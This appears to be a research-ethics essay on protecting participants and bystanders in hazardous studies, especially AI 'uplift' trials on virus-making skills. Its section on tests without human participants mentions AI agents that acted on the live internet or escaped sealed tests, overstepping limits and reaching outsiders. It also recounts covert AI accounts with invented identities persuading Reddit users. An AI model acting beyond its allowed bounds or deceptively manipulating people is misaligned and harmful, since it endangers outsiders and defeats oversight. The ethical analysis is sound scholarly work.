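Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested, without telling the forum's users, whether AI systems could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) notes that the team used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

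The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, roughly one for every 13 comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning. The university later promised an investigation and a review of how it assesses such studies. The researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's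 chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

The people who had posted their opinions were participants in the study, even though, like bystanders, they never enrolled and did not know it existed. The researchers aimed the comments at them and recorded how they responded. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, guidelines for experiments that assign whole groups to different treatments, counts as a participant anyone who is the intended recipient of an experimental intervention or the direct target of an experimental change to their surroundings. The original posters meet both criteria. The moderators also treated them as subjects when they contrasted the study with earlier work that had not experimented on "non-consenting human subjects".

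The philosopher Helen Frowe distinguishes participants, whom a trial risks harming by using them, from bystanders, whom it risks harming as a side effect. The Zurich team needed the posters' reactions to get a result, so it was using them. Calling the posters bystanders would let researchers avoid their duties to participants by keeping a study secret.

Other users are harder to classify. Someone who only read an AI-written comment was exposed to it, but the researchers were probably not collecting data about that reader, and their measure of success concerned the poster who might award a delta. A reader distressed by a made-up story of assault was therefore a bystander to an experiment on somebody else. This means a persuasion study on a public forum can have unwitting participants and bystanders in the same conversation, although one could argue that the team altered the whole forum and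 made everyone there a target.

### When the test has no human participants

Some capability tests involve no human participants. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) acted on the live internet during tests and reached outsiders, as Anthropic disclosed in July and the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. These were not uplift trials, but testing an AI system can harm outsiders whether or not a person is using the system.

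In such a test, a bystander is anyone outside the testing team whom the agent's actions harm. The agent's actions during the evaluation are part of the research, and they can harm people without a participant misusing a skill or a reader applying a finding. Of the four routes, this is closest to the laboratory accident, with the boundary of the test environment in place of the laboratory wall.

At OHRP's workshop, Eyal gave a much graver example of testing that harmed people who were not research subjects. Nuclear weapons tests exposed nearly 125,000 residents of French Polynesia to excessive radiation. The tests had no participants, but those residents should still count as bystanders.

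The condition that victims be identifiable is hard to apply to these trials. Evaluators who believe they have sealed off a test have no list of outsiders who might be affected, though they may be able to work out afterwards from their records whom an agent reached. Definitions also differ on whether they cover organisations. If an agent disrupts a company's computer systems, the company is a third party under Resnik's definition. SACHRP's definition covers only living individuals, so a reviewer using it would have to look for employees or customers who suffered as a result.

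An agent might collect private information about outsiders, and the evaluators might then read it in the test records. If they read it only to find out what damage the agent did, SACHRP's reasoning suggests that the outsiders are still not research subjects. The outsiders would be closer to being subjects if the evaluators began to study how those people had reacted.

An IRB's authority comes from rules about research on human subjects. Nelson said that more than half of the examples he gave the workshop would fall outside those rules, although all of them could affect people. A test of an AI agent with no human participants would ordinarily fall outside the rules too, so an evaluator could comply with every such rule without asking anyone to consider bystanders.

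## What participants are owed, and what risk they carry out

An uplift trial can harm a volunteer, and the volunteer can later use what they learned to harm someone else. Protecting one person sometimes makes it harder to protect another. For example, the right to quit at any time lets volunteers leave a room they think is dangerous, but they take what they learned there with them.

### Harm to the participant

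The obvious hazards of bench work are cuts, spills and infections. Jamrozik and Selgelid interviewed 45 scientists and ethicists for *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*. The interviewees agreed that studies that could cause lasting harm need, at a minimum, careful precautions, long-term follow-up and a system for compensating anyone who suffers such harm. Hong and colleagues report that follow-up at Active Site ended on the last day of laboratory work. This probably missed very little, because the materials were harmless. In a trial with infectious material, the same schedule could miss an infection caught in the last few days that took a week to cause symptoms.

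Volunteers also can't weigh risks that earlier researchers didn't disclose. One researcher told Jamrozik and Selgelid about an unpublished case of presumed arthritis after a challenge trial with a gut infection. The missing accident record from the Active Site trial matters because later consent forms can only describe harms that someone has disclosed.

A volunteer's records could cause them trouble years later. A log of someone asking an AI system how to produce a virus looks suspicious to a reader who doesn't know that a study set the task. The codes that Hong and colleagues used to keep the testing fair, along with pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", would also have made a leaked log harder to trace to a volunteer. Confidentiality probably needs an exception for a volunteer who seems to be planning an attack, and volunteers should hear about it before they enrol.

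Distress is harder to predict. Hong and colleagues asked participants about frustration and effort and found similar levels in both groups, but those questions measure how demanding the work felt. They would not detect the distress of a student who later reads in a newspaper that growing cells all summer was practice for building a virus.

### Consent when the purpose is hidden

Organisers have a reason to withhold a study's purpose. Volunteers who know that it concerns biological weapons may avoid questions they would otherwise ask, or try unusually hard to show that the AI system is dangerous. Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, acknowledge the general problem that explaining a study's purpose improves consent but can undermine research that depends on deception. They leave open how to resolve it.

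In uplift trials, hiding the study's purpose from volunteers may make them less self-conscious, but it's not clear that it makes the test more realistic overall. The attacker whom the trial imitates knows exactly what the virus is for, so a volunteer who thinks the study is about learning biology differs from that attacker in one more way.

Volunteers need to know any fact that could change a reasonable person's decision to take part. They don't need to know the researchers' hypothesis or the exact threshold for success, but the purpose of an uplift trial plausibly could change their decision. Some people would refuse to help with any research on biological weapons. Others, such as those hoping for a security clearance, might worry about having the study on their record. If the consent form describes only the bench work, volunteers accept a risk they don't know about.

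*Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a review of guidelines on omitting consent altogether, found that all of them require the study to pose no more than minimal risk. Withholding one fact is a smaller departure than omitting consent, so this requirement doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that the case for withholding weakens as the hazard rises.

As a reasonable compromise, organisers could tell everyone that the study examines whether AI helps people acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse, but withhold how each task matches a step in making a virus. They would normally explain the rest afterwards, but in a hazardous trial a full debriefing would tell volunteers which dangerous steps they had just learned to perform. The organisers might have to withhold that part permanently, and they should say so at the start. Withholding it hardly matters in the Active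 Site case, since Hong and colleagues themselves published how the tasks match the steps.

### Payment

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. At the $26.25 an hour that Active Site advertised in 2026, a participant would earn about $4,100 for 39 four-hour sessions before any bonus, which is a lot of money for many undergraduates.

The usual worry is that money leads people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. *Are SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Trials Ethical?*, an NHS summary of a medical journal's viewpoint, lists "suspiciously high" remuneration among the objections to deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19. The worry seems right if the money clouds people's judgement or gives them a reason to lie. In an uplift trial, someone who hides a health problem could get hurt, and someone who hides laboratory experience distorts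 the results. But if the money only makes an acceptable job attractive, cutting it leaves volunteers facing the same risk for less pay.

Ethicists also disagree about whether pay should rise with risk. *A few remarks on limits of research risks and research payments* (Różyńska, 2022) points to three arguments that it should, but acknowledges that the field has reached no consensus. *Compensating for research risk* (Fernandez Lynch, 2020) holds that paying people for risk is permissible but not obligatory.

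According to *Pesticide Testing on Human Subjects*, most agencies and commentators think reviewers should not count payment of any amount as a benefit when weighing a study's risks. Otherwise a rich sponsor could make almost any study acceptable by paying participants more. If payment does not count, only social value can justify the risks of an uplift trial.

*Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* argues that paying people to take risks in a study without social value wrongfully treats them as mere means. If the study has social value, people can take part mainly for that reason, even if they also accept the money. This argument is harder to apply to a trial that hides its purpose, because volunteers can't take part for the sake of biosecurity if they haven't been told the trial is about it. They might still want to help scientists understand how people learn, but that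 isn't the benefit that justified putting them at risk.

A smaller problem is that a large completion bonus, due on the last day, could keep participants in a laboratory they have come to think is unsafe. Those who leave early keep the wages they have earned and lose only the bonus, which is arguably not a penalty, but the bonus could still influence their decision. Organisers can avoid most of this pressure by keeping the bonus modest or paying it in instalments.

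### Whether an adult may accept any risk

*Towards Identifying an Upper Limit of Risk* (2020) notes that there is no consensus on whether people should be able to consent to high risks for the benefit of others. Proposed limits vary widely. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* mentions a 1% risk of death and the risk of living organ donation, as well as stricter proposals that would allow only minimal risk in infection trials. Jamrozik and Selgelid add another possible limit, the risks of a dangerous public service such as firefighting.

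Some philosophers oppose any upper limit on the risk to participants. *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), a philosophy blog post, argues that public policy should promote the overall good and respect people's choices about their own lives. On this view, if participants give informed consent, the risk only has to be proportionate to the social value of what researchers learn. Eyal (2020), in *Is There an Ethical Upper Limit on Risks to Study Participants?*, also denies that there is a level of risk to participants that no study's value could justify. Quigley (2024), in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, starts from a test proposed by the philosopher Alex London, which compares research risks with similar risks that society accepts elsewhere. Quigley sees no good reason to exclude volunteer soldiers from the comparison, and including them leaves essentially no cap.

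Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, defend a limit on the risks that studies may pose, even to consenting adults. They imagine a study that gives ten consenting adults a 50% chance of dying, in return for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the deaths, but they still think the study would be wrong. They don't want to base this judgment on damage to public trust, because the study might then be acceptable if the researchers could keep it secret.

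Segal and Wendler argue that consent itself has limits. People make mistakes, and they are better off without the power to authorise others to play Russian roulette with them. Respecting a person also means taking their interest in staying alive seriously, even when they offer to give it up. Segal and Wendler don't name a maximum risk, but they think adults can consent to a kidney biopsy done purely for research, for which estimates of the risk of death run from about 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 1,000. They compare this with donating a kidney, which kills roughly 3 to 6 in 10,000 donors.

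The 50% example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because readers doubt that such a remote benefit would outweigh five expected deaths. An opponent of ceilings could demand much better evidence of benefit as the risk rises, and would then reject most of the studies a ceiling would rule out. The two sides would disagree mainly about studies with a large, well-established benefit and a high risk to the volunteers. No laboratory uplift trial with published materials is close to meeting that description.

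### How bystanders change the argument

Quigley assumes that people who volunteer for these risks clearly harm nobody else. That may not be true of an uplift trial, since participants can leave with an infection or a skill they acquired there. Volunteers can consent only for themselves, so if a flatmate's risk rises with the volunteer's, removing the limit on the volunteer's risk does not justify the risk to the flatmate.

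Eyal (2020), in *Study bystanders and ethical treatment of study participants*, argues that thinking about bystanders also casts doubt on the ceiling. For example, suppose that in an emergency the organisers could protect the neighbours by sealing the laboratory, but doing so would push the risk to the volunteers inside above the ceiling. To respect the ceiling, the organisers would have to leave the doors open and move the risk from people who agreed to it onto people who didn't, which seems wrong. A defender of ceilings can reply that nobody should run the trial in that building. That's usually the right answer, but it becomes harder to accept as the value of the trial grows.

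Bystanders are also a reason to look at a trial's total risk. Eyal, in *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, distinguishes the risk to each participant from the risk that somebody in the group gets hurt, and thinks that both matter. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of serious injury, the chance of at least one injury is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 153 volunteers each face a 1% risk of injury, there is a 79% chance that at least one will be injured. If 20 volunteers each face a 2% risk, the chance is 33%. The smaller trial is therefore less likely to injure anyone, even though each volunteer in it faces twice the risk. The same calculation applies to the risk to outsiders, because what any one volunteer takes home could harm them.

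### Screening for intent

Organisers have the most control over who learns a skill before anyone enrols. They can interview applicants, check identities and references, and look at criminal records. But very few applicants are likely to be dangerous. Suppose that one in 10,000 is, and that screening catches 90% of dangerous people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 300 applicants, it would flag about 15 harmless people, and almost certainly none of the 300 would be dangerous. Those harmless people could suffer if the organisers kept a record of why they rejected them.

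This may still be worth doing when the trial teaches something dangerous, because a single miss could be catastrophic. It achieves much less when the tasks are ordinary university techniques.

Screening also makes a trial's result harder to apply to real attackers, because the people who pass it resemble them less. Someone planning an attack might work through the night, ignore safety rules and keep going after failures that would make a paid student give up. Selecting for clean records and good references probably removes some people who would behave this way. The comparison between the groups with and without AI remains fair as long as the organisers screen everyone before random assignment. But a screened trial will understate the uplift for attackers if determined people get more out of an AI system than cautious ones do, and overstate it if determined people would have succeeded without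 AI.

Organisers cannot settle this by enrolling attackers, but they can reduce the problem by screening applicants only for intent, not education or experience, and by reporting how many people they excluded and why.

### Leaving with a skill

Schaefer and Wertheimer point out in *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010) that virtually all guidelines recognise this right, but that ethicists have offered surprisingly little justification for it. A plausible justification is that people have the same freedom elsewhere. They can quit a job, for example, even when leaving is unwise. Organisers should expect volunteers to use this right. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues counted 25 of the 153 participants as having left early or attended too few sessions.

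Isolating an infected volunteer works because the infection usually ends, but a skill learned in a trial can't be quarantined or taken back, though it may fade. Monitoring people for years because they once learned to grow cells would be out of proportion to the danger and unfair to people who had volunteered to help. Lighter follow-up is easier to defend if volunteers agree to it in advance and can stop answering at any time. Organisers could ask after six months and after a year whether anyone had approached them about the work, whether they had tried any of it elsewhere, and whether taking part had caused them problems. This would mostly help honest participants, because someone with bad intentions would lie or not reply. A missing reply would be weak evidence of bad intentions, since many harmless people don't answer surveys either.

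Volunteers can leave a trial on any day, so most of the containment has to happen before anyone learns anything dangerous. Reviewers should consider what someone could do with half the training as well as with all of it. Organisers can put the most sensitive task last, or give it to different people. If a volunteer who left half-trained would be a serious danger, organisers shouldn't start the trial in that form.

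### A volunteer who wants to keep the notes

Suppose a volunteer quits in the fourth week of an eight-week trial and asks to keep their laboratory notebook, saying they have a biology course in the autumn. The notebook contains procedures that worked, records of failures and long passages copied from an AI system.

Steel and Wendler argue that researchers may impose a condition on participants if it serves one of the ethical requirements of research, such as a favourable balance of risks and benefits, without conflicting with another. The condition doesn't have to be scientifically necessary. Studies of psychoactive drugs, for instance, make people stay at the clinic until the effects wear off, which protects them and others on the road but doesn't help to answer the research question. A rule that notebooks stay with the study could be acceptable on the same grounds.

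Such a rule wouldn't be coercive either, under the definition that Steel and Wendler take from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. He defines coercion as threatening to deprive someone of something they have a right to unless they do what you want. Nobody has a right to join a trial on terms that let them keep the notes. But the organisers have to state the rule before people enrol. If they don't, the volunteer has a fair complaint, and withholding wages already earned until the notebook is returned would be coercion.

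Hong and colleagues stored participants' notebooks on Google Drive as part of the study data. In a trial like theirs, whether participants get a copy should depend on what the notes contain. Notes on growing ordinary cells contain little that isn't in a textbook, and withholding them would cause resentment for almost no gain in safety. The organisers could hand over a copy after removing anything sensitive that came from a model running without its safety classifiers.

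If a volunteer's notes describe a hazardous process, the organisers should keep all of them. The volunteer will still remember a good deal, but people tend to forget exact details sooner than the general idea, and the notes preserve those details. A volunteer's request to keep the notes is weak evidence about their motives, since many students would want to keep a month's work.

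## Whether bystanders may be put at risk without consent

A hazardous trial can put volunteers' flatmates and neighbours at risk, and unlike the volunteers, they can't refuse it. Robert Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) that US rules set no specific limit on the risk that research may pose to people outside a study, and don't require researchers to ask for those people's consent. Some ethicists conclude that researchers should expose bystanders to almost no risk. Others think researchers may sometimes expose bystanders, without their consent, to risks that a participant would have to agree to first.

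### The argument from missing consent

The case for strict protection is short:

1. Researchers may put a person at risk only because that person has agreed to it.
2. Bystanders have not agreed, and researchers usually can't ask them.
3. So researchers may expose bystanders to almost no risk.

The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. *Does benefit justify research with children?* makes the weaker claim that an adult's informed consent *helps* to justify exposing them to research risks. If so, something else might justify the risk when consent is missing. The same paper notes that the question of whether people may be put at risk without consent also arises outside research, for example when governments decide how to store radioactive waste.

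Researchers can't ask strangers on a volunteer's bus for consent. They may be able to ask a flatmate, but asking can cause other problems. Fernandez Lynch told OHRP's workshop that informing third parties might reveal who is in the study or interfere with the participant's own choice. The flatmate might also refuse, which she described as one of the most challenging situations because it's unclear whether someone at risk should be able to stop another adult from enrolling.

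The conclusion allows "almost no risk" because a ban on all risk would rule out practically every study. A panel that advised on infecting volunteers with Zika virus adopted a similar standard. But the conclusion follows only if nothing except consent can justify more than a trivial risk, and the weaker version of the premise does not establish that.

Shah instead compares bystanders with people enrolled in research without their consent, which US rules usually allow only in studies that pose minimal risk. At OHRP's workshop, she said she saw no good moral distinction between the two groups, since neither has agreed to anything. It is therefore hard to explain why the rules should protect one group and not the other. Shah did mention an argument for treating them differently. Nobody has yet written detailed rules for bystanders, so whoever does could correct mistakes in the rules for participants,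 and might allow more risk.

Shah also pointed out that consent gives people information as well as control. People who know about a hazard can avoid it or take precautions, as they already do with familiar dangers, but they can't guard against one they have never heard of. Her example was Zika in a place where the virus does not normally circulate. Someone who had never travelled to an affected country would not expect to encounter the virus at home or know how to avoid it.

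If novices handled an unusual pathogen in a laboratory and a neighbour developed a fever, neither the neighbour nor their doctor would have reason to connect it with the trial. The organisers could reduce this problem without getting anyone's consent, for instance by telling the local hospital which symptoms to look for and whom to call. They might prefer this to putting a notice on the street, which could attract people who want the material or the skills.

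### Using people and endangering them

Two philosophers reject the comparison on which Shah's argument depends. Walen (2020) argues in *Using, risking, and consent* that researchers must normally get participants' consent before exposing them to substantial risks because they use participants as a means of conducting the study. Researchers may also endanger bystanders but don't use them, so Walen concludes that bystanders' consent is less often necessary, even when the risks are similar.

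Frowe (2020), in *Bystanders, risks, and consent*, also argues that it is very hard to justify harmfully using people without their consent, but easier to justify harming them as a side effect. She thinks researchers may sometimes expose a person to a significant risk of serious harm for the sake of others without that person's consent.

A standard philosophical example, described in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, 2022), makes the distinction clearer. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone at a switch diverts it down a sidetrack, where, in the usual version, it will kill one person. Many people would turn the switch but would not push someone in front of the trolley to stop it, though either choice kills one person and saves five. Diverting the trolley would still save the five if the sidetrack were empty, whereas pushing someone works only because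 that person's body blocks the way.

Participants are more like the person who gets pushed, because an uplift trial produces no result unless somebody attempts the tasks. A neighbour is more like the person on the sidetrack, because the trial would go the same way if the neighbour moved to another city.

This distinction may explain why the premise about consent seems so plausible. In most studies, the people at greatest risk are the ones the researchers are using, so a rule about using people looks like a rule about risk in general. The distinction also weakens Shah's comparison. Researchers still use a participant they enrol without consent. If that is why the rules limit the risk so tightly, the reason does not extend to the participant's flatmate, whom the researchers are not using.

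Shah's point about unfamiliar dangers still holds, because it doesn't depend on researchers using anyone. A flatmate who has never heard of an infection is just as unprepared for it whether or not the researchers needed anyone to catch it.

Hanser (2020) is more cautious than Walen or Frowe. In *Risky research and bystander consent*, he warns against assuming that people have only weak rights against researchers because they are "merely bystanders". He can easily imagine cases in which researchers would need a bystander's informed consent, depending partly on how the research endangers that person. If a laboratory's exhaust vent blew straight into the flat upstairs, for example, the tenant would have a strong complaint even though the researchers would have preferred the flat to be empty.

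### Whether a larger gain permits a larger risk

Frowe also objects to a fixed, very low limit on the risk to bystanders, arguing that the permissible risk depends on what the trial could achieve. Two trials might carry the same small chance of infecting a neighbour, but one repeats a well-known result while the other could reveal that a model due for release gives novices real help in making a pandemic virus. A fixed limit has to allow both or forbid both. It seems more reasonable to allow only the second, at least if the organisers can't get the answer more safely.

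Philosophers call the underlying idea a lesser-evil justification. As Gordon-Solmon and Pummer define it, a person may act against someone's rights if doing so prevents a harm that is great enough compared with the strength of those rights. Frowe claims that people who have such a justification must almost always act on it, which Gordon-Solmon and Pummer deny. Applied to research, her claim would suggest that organisers who may endanger the neighbours for a large enough gain usually have a duty to go ahead. One can reject her claim and still agree that a more valuable trial can justify more risk.

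The people who estimate the gain from a trial usually want to run it, so they may be too optimistic. If the limit on risk rises with the estimated gain, their optimism can expose neighbours to more risk than a fixed limit would allow. This is a good reason to have somebody else make the estimate, but it doesn't show that the size of the gain is irrelevant.

Frowe also asks whether a trial may expose a bystander to more risk if that bystander could benefit from it. An example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a trial lowered everyone's lifetime risk of dying in a biological attack by 1 in 10 million, but raised the risk of death for 5,000 people near the laboratory by 1 in a million. Among eight billion people, it would prevent about 800 deaths on average and cause 0.005 near the laboratory. But each of the 5,000 neighbours would take on ten times as much risk as the trial removed for them.

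The trial gives these neighbours some benefit but leaves each of them worse off overall. If the benefit has to exceed the risk for each person, the trial does not meet that requirement, even though it prevents far more deaths than it causes. The organisers could reduce the neighbours' excess risk by moving to a remote site or by offering them a vaccine, if one exists.

A bystander who benefits overall might still object to not being asked. A patient can refuse a drug that would almost certainly help, and doctors have to respect that. If Walen and Frowe are right, a bystander has a weaker claim to be asked than a patient does, so the benefit can count for more.

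### Drivers, shed viruses and novices

Driving supports the view that consent isn't always necessary. As Steel notes, a driver imposes a tiny risk of a fatal accident on every pedestrian along the road, and pedestrians have no right to be asked beforehand. The driver doesn't need them to be there.

But driving differs from a hazardous trial. Pedestrians know about cars and learn as children how to cross a road. Many of them also drive, or depend on people who do, and the law sets speed limits and makes careless drivers pay for injuries. People living near a laboratory may have none of these protections from its trials. So the example supports both Walen and Frowe on consent and Shah's claim that unfamiliar risks deserve extra caution.

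Suppose a carmaker tests new brakes by driving at pedestrians to see whether the car stops in time. The chance of hitting someone might be no higher than on an ordinary drive, but most people would find this test outrageous. The carmaker is using the pedestrians, because it needs someone in the road to get its result.

In a vaccine trial, whether bystanders should be asked for consent can also depend on the study's aim, even when the physical risk is the same. Suppose volunteers receive a live, weakened virus and shed it for a few days. Household members who might catch a vaccine virus this way were one of Resnik's examples at OHRP's workshop. If the researchers only want to know whether the vaccine protects the volunteers, they don't need the virus to reach anyone else, and any infection at home is a side effect. If they want to learn how easily the vaccine virus spreads, they need people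 at home to be exposed, so they should ask for those people's consent. Kimmelman suggested at the workshop that reviewers could sometimes deal with risks to third parties this way, by reclassifying those people as subjects.

An uplift trial is harder to classify because outsiders' vulnerability is part of the reason for running it. Organisers test whether a novice could make a virus because viruses can hurt people. A more realistic trial might also use a more dangerous agent because it can infect people, and this property would put the neighbours at risk. The organisers may therefore seem to be using the neighbours' vulnerability.

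Most trial designs don't need bystanders to be at risk to produce their results. In a virology trial with novices, the result matters because people in general can catch viruses, whether or not the laboratory's neighbours are in danger. If everyone within a mile were away for the summer, the novices would succeed at the same rate and the result would be just as informative. Organisers could test any design by asking whether they would learn as much if bystanders were completely safe.

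Some trials would measure how bystanders behave. Organisers might want to know whether a novice could work with something hazardous in a rented flat without the neighbours noticing, or could persuade a supplier's staff to sell a restricted material. Telling the neighbours or staff about the test would ruin it, so the organisers could not get proper consent. They would have to make the test harmless, for example by having the novice ask the staff for something that poses no danger.

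The same distinction applies to tests of AI agents. If an agent escapes a sealed test and disrupts a stranger's website, the harm to the owner is a side effect. Evaluators who deliberately release the agent on real websites because imitation ones are too easy would be using the owners of those sites.

It is less clear whether researchers are using bystanders when they benefit from an exposure that they would have caused anyway. Suppose the organisers of a series of trials count infections among the neighbours and cite a low count as evidence that the next trial is safe. If using people depends on intention, the organisers haven't used the neighbours, because they didn't expose anyone in order to get the count. But if it depends on whether the exposure contributes to a useful result, perhaps they have. *Never Merely as a Means* (2022) warns that nobody can meaningfully apply the principle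 against using people merely as a means without first identifying what counts as such use. In this example the intention seems more important, because refusing to count infections would leave the neighbours in the same danger and make later trials less safe.

The distinction therefore works well for accidents and for infections that participants carry home. It explains why organisers don't always need bystanders' consent. It doesn't show how much risk organisers may impose, and it doesn't excuse them for keeping bystanders ignorant of a danger that bystanders could have avoided.

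### Whether a community can consent

If organisers can't get consent from every bystander, they might seek it from the community as a whole. Some writers still want individual consent. Steel quotes one who says researchers should get consent from anyone a release of genetically modified insects might affect.

Steel points out that if bystanders had the same rights as participants, every one of them would have to agree to the study, and any of them could stop it later by changing their mind. Even an ordinary drug trial adds traffic and makes parking harder, so nearly all research would need unanimous agreement from a large group of people who would never reach it.

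Vetoes can also conflict. In another of Steel's examples, driving slightly raises the risk to a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly raises the risk that the floor will collapse on the neighbour downstairs. If both people could veto the option that endangers them, neither option would be allowed. An uplift trial can create a similar conflict, because running it may endanger people nearby, while cancelling it may leave others exposed to a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

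At OHRP's workshop, Herington reached a similar conclusion about vetoes. If a participant objects to a study, they can leave and the study can continue without them. A neighbour lives where the risk is, so researchers can respect their objection only by stopping the study or moving it. Since a community will rarely be unanimous, it needs some fair procedure for settling disagreements.

He does not think experts can settle the question themselves. They disagree about how large the risks and benefits are, and residents disagree about how much those risks and benefits matter. Even if the experts calculated correctly, deciding for residents would fail to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Without clear political authority, the experts would have no legitimate power to decide for the community.

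Herington concludes that the question belongs to the theory of justice, which concerns how a society distributes benefits and burdens among its members. Reviewers would then ask who bears the risk, and whether a trial has to leave each person better off or only the population as a whole, as in the example with invented numbers above. Herington observes that research risks often fall on people who are already worse off, while the benefits go to the well off. An uplift trial could follow this pattern if its organisers rented the cheapest suitable building in a poor district. Reviewers who assessed each trial separately might also miss that every trial in a series was held near the same neighbours.

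He does leave room for some individual vetoes, possibly over risks to bodily autonomy, personal conscience or equal citizenship. Any infection affects somebody's body, so the exception for bodily autonomy could give a veto to anyone at risk of infection. It would be more workable if it covered deliberate interference, such as releasing a virus that researchers want people to catch, but not small risks of an accident. The veto would then apply in much the same cases where Walen and Frowe would require consent.

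Steel thinks communities in democratic states have usually given permission already. Their elected governments make the laws that govern research, so researchers who follow those laws have the only community consent they need. He admits that real democracies represent some groups badly, but argues that if this cancelled a government's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over taxes, food safety and everything else.

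This argument is more persuasive for established kinds of research than for uplift trials. A legislature that has never considered whether novices may practise with hazardous organisms has not decided to allow it, and some privately funded trials may not need formal ethics review at all. Steel could reply that every new activity begins before legislators have considered it and that voters can demand a law, but they can't do so if they don't know the trials exist. A contagious organism could also cross a border and infect people who have no vote in the country that allowed the trial.

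Organisers might be tempted to move a hazardous trial to a country where the government doesn't represent the people at risk. Steel compares such a population to an unconscious patient with no relative to speak for them. Doctors may treat that patient if waiting would do harm and hardly anyone would refuse the treatment. Steel would accept a study of reflective roof coatings on these terms, because almost everybody wants a cooler house. A trial that put people at risk to learn about biological weapons would be much harder to defend, since many of them might well refuse.

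It is also hard to say which community should decide. Steel discusses a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. Gay men who had not enrolled had a stake in the trial, but so did every other sexually active person in France, because it could have affected antibiotic resistance. He finds no natural limit to who should count as part of the affected community. For an uplift trial with an organism that could spread from person to person, that community might be the whole world. But if the worst plausible accident were a chemical spill confined to one building, the organisers could speak to every tenant.

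### What consultation adds

Consultation can still improve a decision that the community doesn't control. At OHRP's workshop, Hausman suggested that consultation might work like a surrogate's consent for a patient who can't give it. Fernandez Lynch doubted this because people at a public meeting don't speak for one particular person, as a surrogate does. She saw consultation as a way to find and reduce possible harms. The researchers would then judge whether the remaining risk was reasonable, and tell people enough to let them take precautions.

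US rules require researchers to consult the community before testing emergency treatments on patients too ill to consent. The Food and Drug Administration expects researchers to consider the community's views but, as Steel notes, does not require them to follow those views.

Local people often know things that researchers don't. One panellist at OHRP's workshop described plans to send investigators into homes after Hurricane Katrina. Through community consultations, the investigators learned of dangerous living conditions and bomb threats and could prepare for them. Resnik thought consultation had worked well with indigenous populations exposed to arsenic in their groundwater. He was less enthusiastic about trials of genetically modified mosquitoes, where environmental groups from outside the community had driven the controversy, and he warned that unnecessary consultation can "just lead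 to trouble".

Poor consultation can make people angrier. In the early 2000s, researchers planned trials in Cambodia and Cameroon of a drug to prevent HIV infection. According to Steel, both teams consulted people beforehand, but in Cameroon the funders kept the early interviews confidential, which fed suspicions of a cover-up. In Cambodia, a sex workers' union and others asked for insurance that would continue after the trial, and repeated public meetings left people feeling stonewalled. Rumours spread, including one that the drug contained HIV, and the authorities in both countries cancelled the trials. Steel thinks better engagement might have saved them, but he acknowledges that the evidence on what engagement achieves is weak.

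An uplift trial would easily attract similar rumours, and its organisers would have more to keep secret. They could still tell neighbours which organism or chemical the laboratory held, what the worst plausible accident would look like and whom to call, without describing the tasks or the AI systems' answers. They should do so early, because neighbours may raise problems that affect the plans. For example, the organisers need to know that a nursery downstairs shares the building's ventilation before they sign the lease. Lavery complained at OHRP's workshop that researchers too often consult people only after fixing the protocol and the budget, when they can no longer change much.

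## What trials that infect volunteers decided about outsiders

Medical researchers face a similar problem in challenge trials, which infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. A volunteer who goes home too early can infect people who have never heard of the study. More than 40,000 people have taken part in such trials since the Second World War, according to Jamrozik and Selgelid's *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* (2020). The organisers therefore have much more experience of protecting outsiders than anyone who runs uplift trials.

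### What the Zika panel decided

Zika virus spreads mainly through mosquito bites and usually causes mild illness or none, but infection during pregnancy can severely damage the baby's brain. In 2016, after a large outbreak in the Americas, researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers in the United States to study the virus and test vaccines. The two potential funders, a branch of the US National Institutes of Health and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, asked an independent panel whether, and under what conditions, such a challenge trial could be ethically justified. Shah chaired the panel, and Kimmelman and Fernandez Lynch were members. The panel did not review a protocol (Palacios and Shah, *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*, 2019), so its answer applied to Zika challenge trials in general.

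In *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), a panel thought that infecting volunteers with Zika could be justified in principle but that it was too early to run a trial.

The risk to volunteers was not the main obstacle. The worst known danger to them was Guillain-Barré syndrome, which damages the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord and sometimes causes paralysis. The best estimates are 1.1 to 2.3 cases per 10,000 Zika infections. In one study of 70 patients with the syndrome, a third were still making substantial changes to their work, hobbies or social lives three to five years later.

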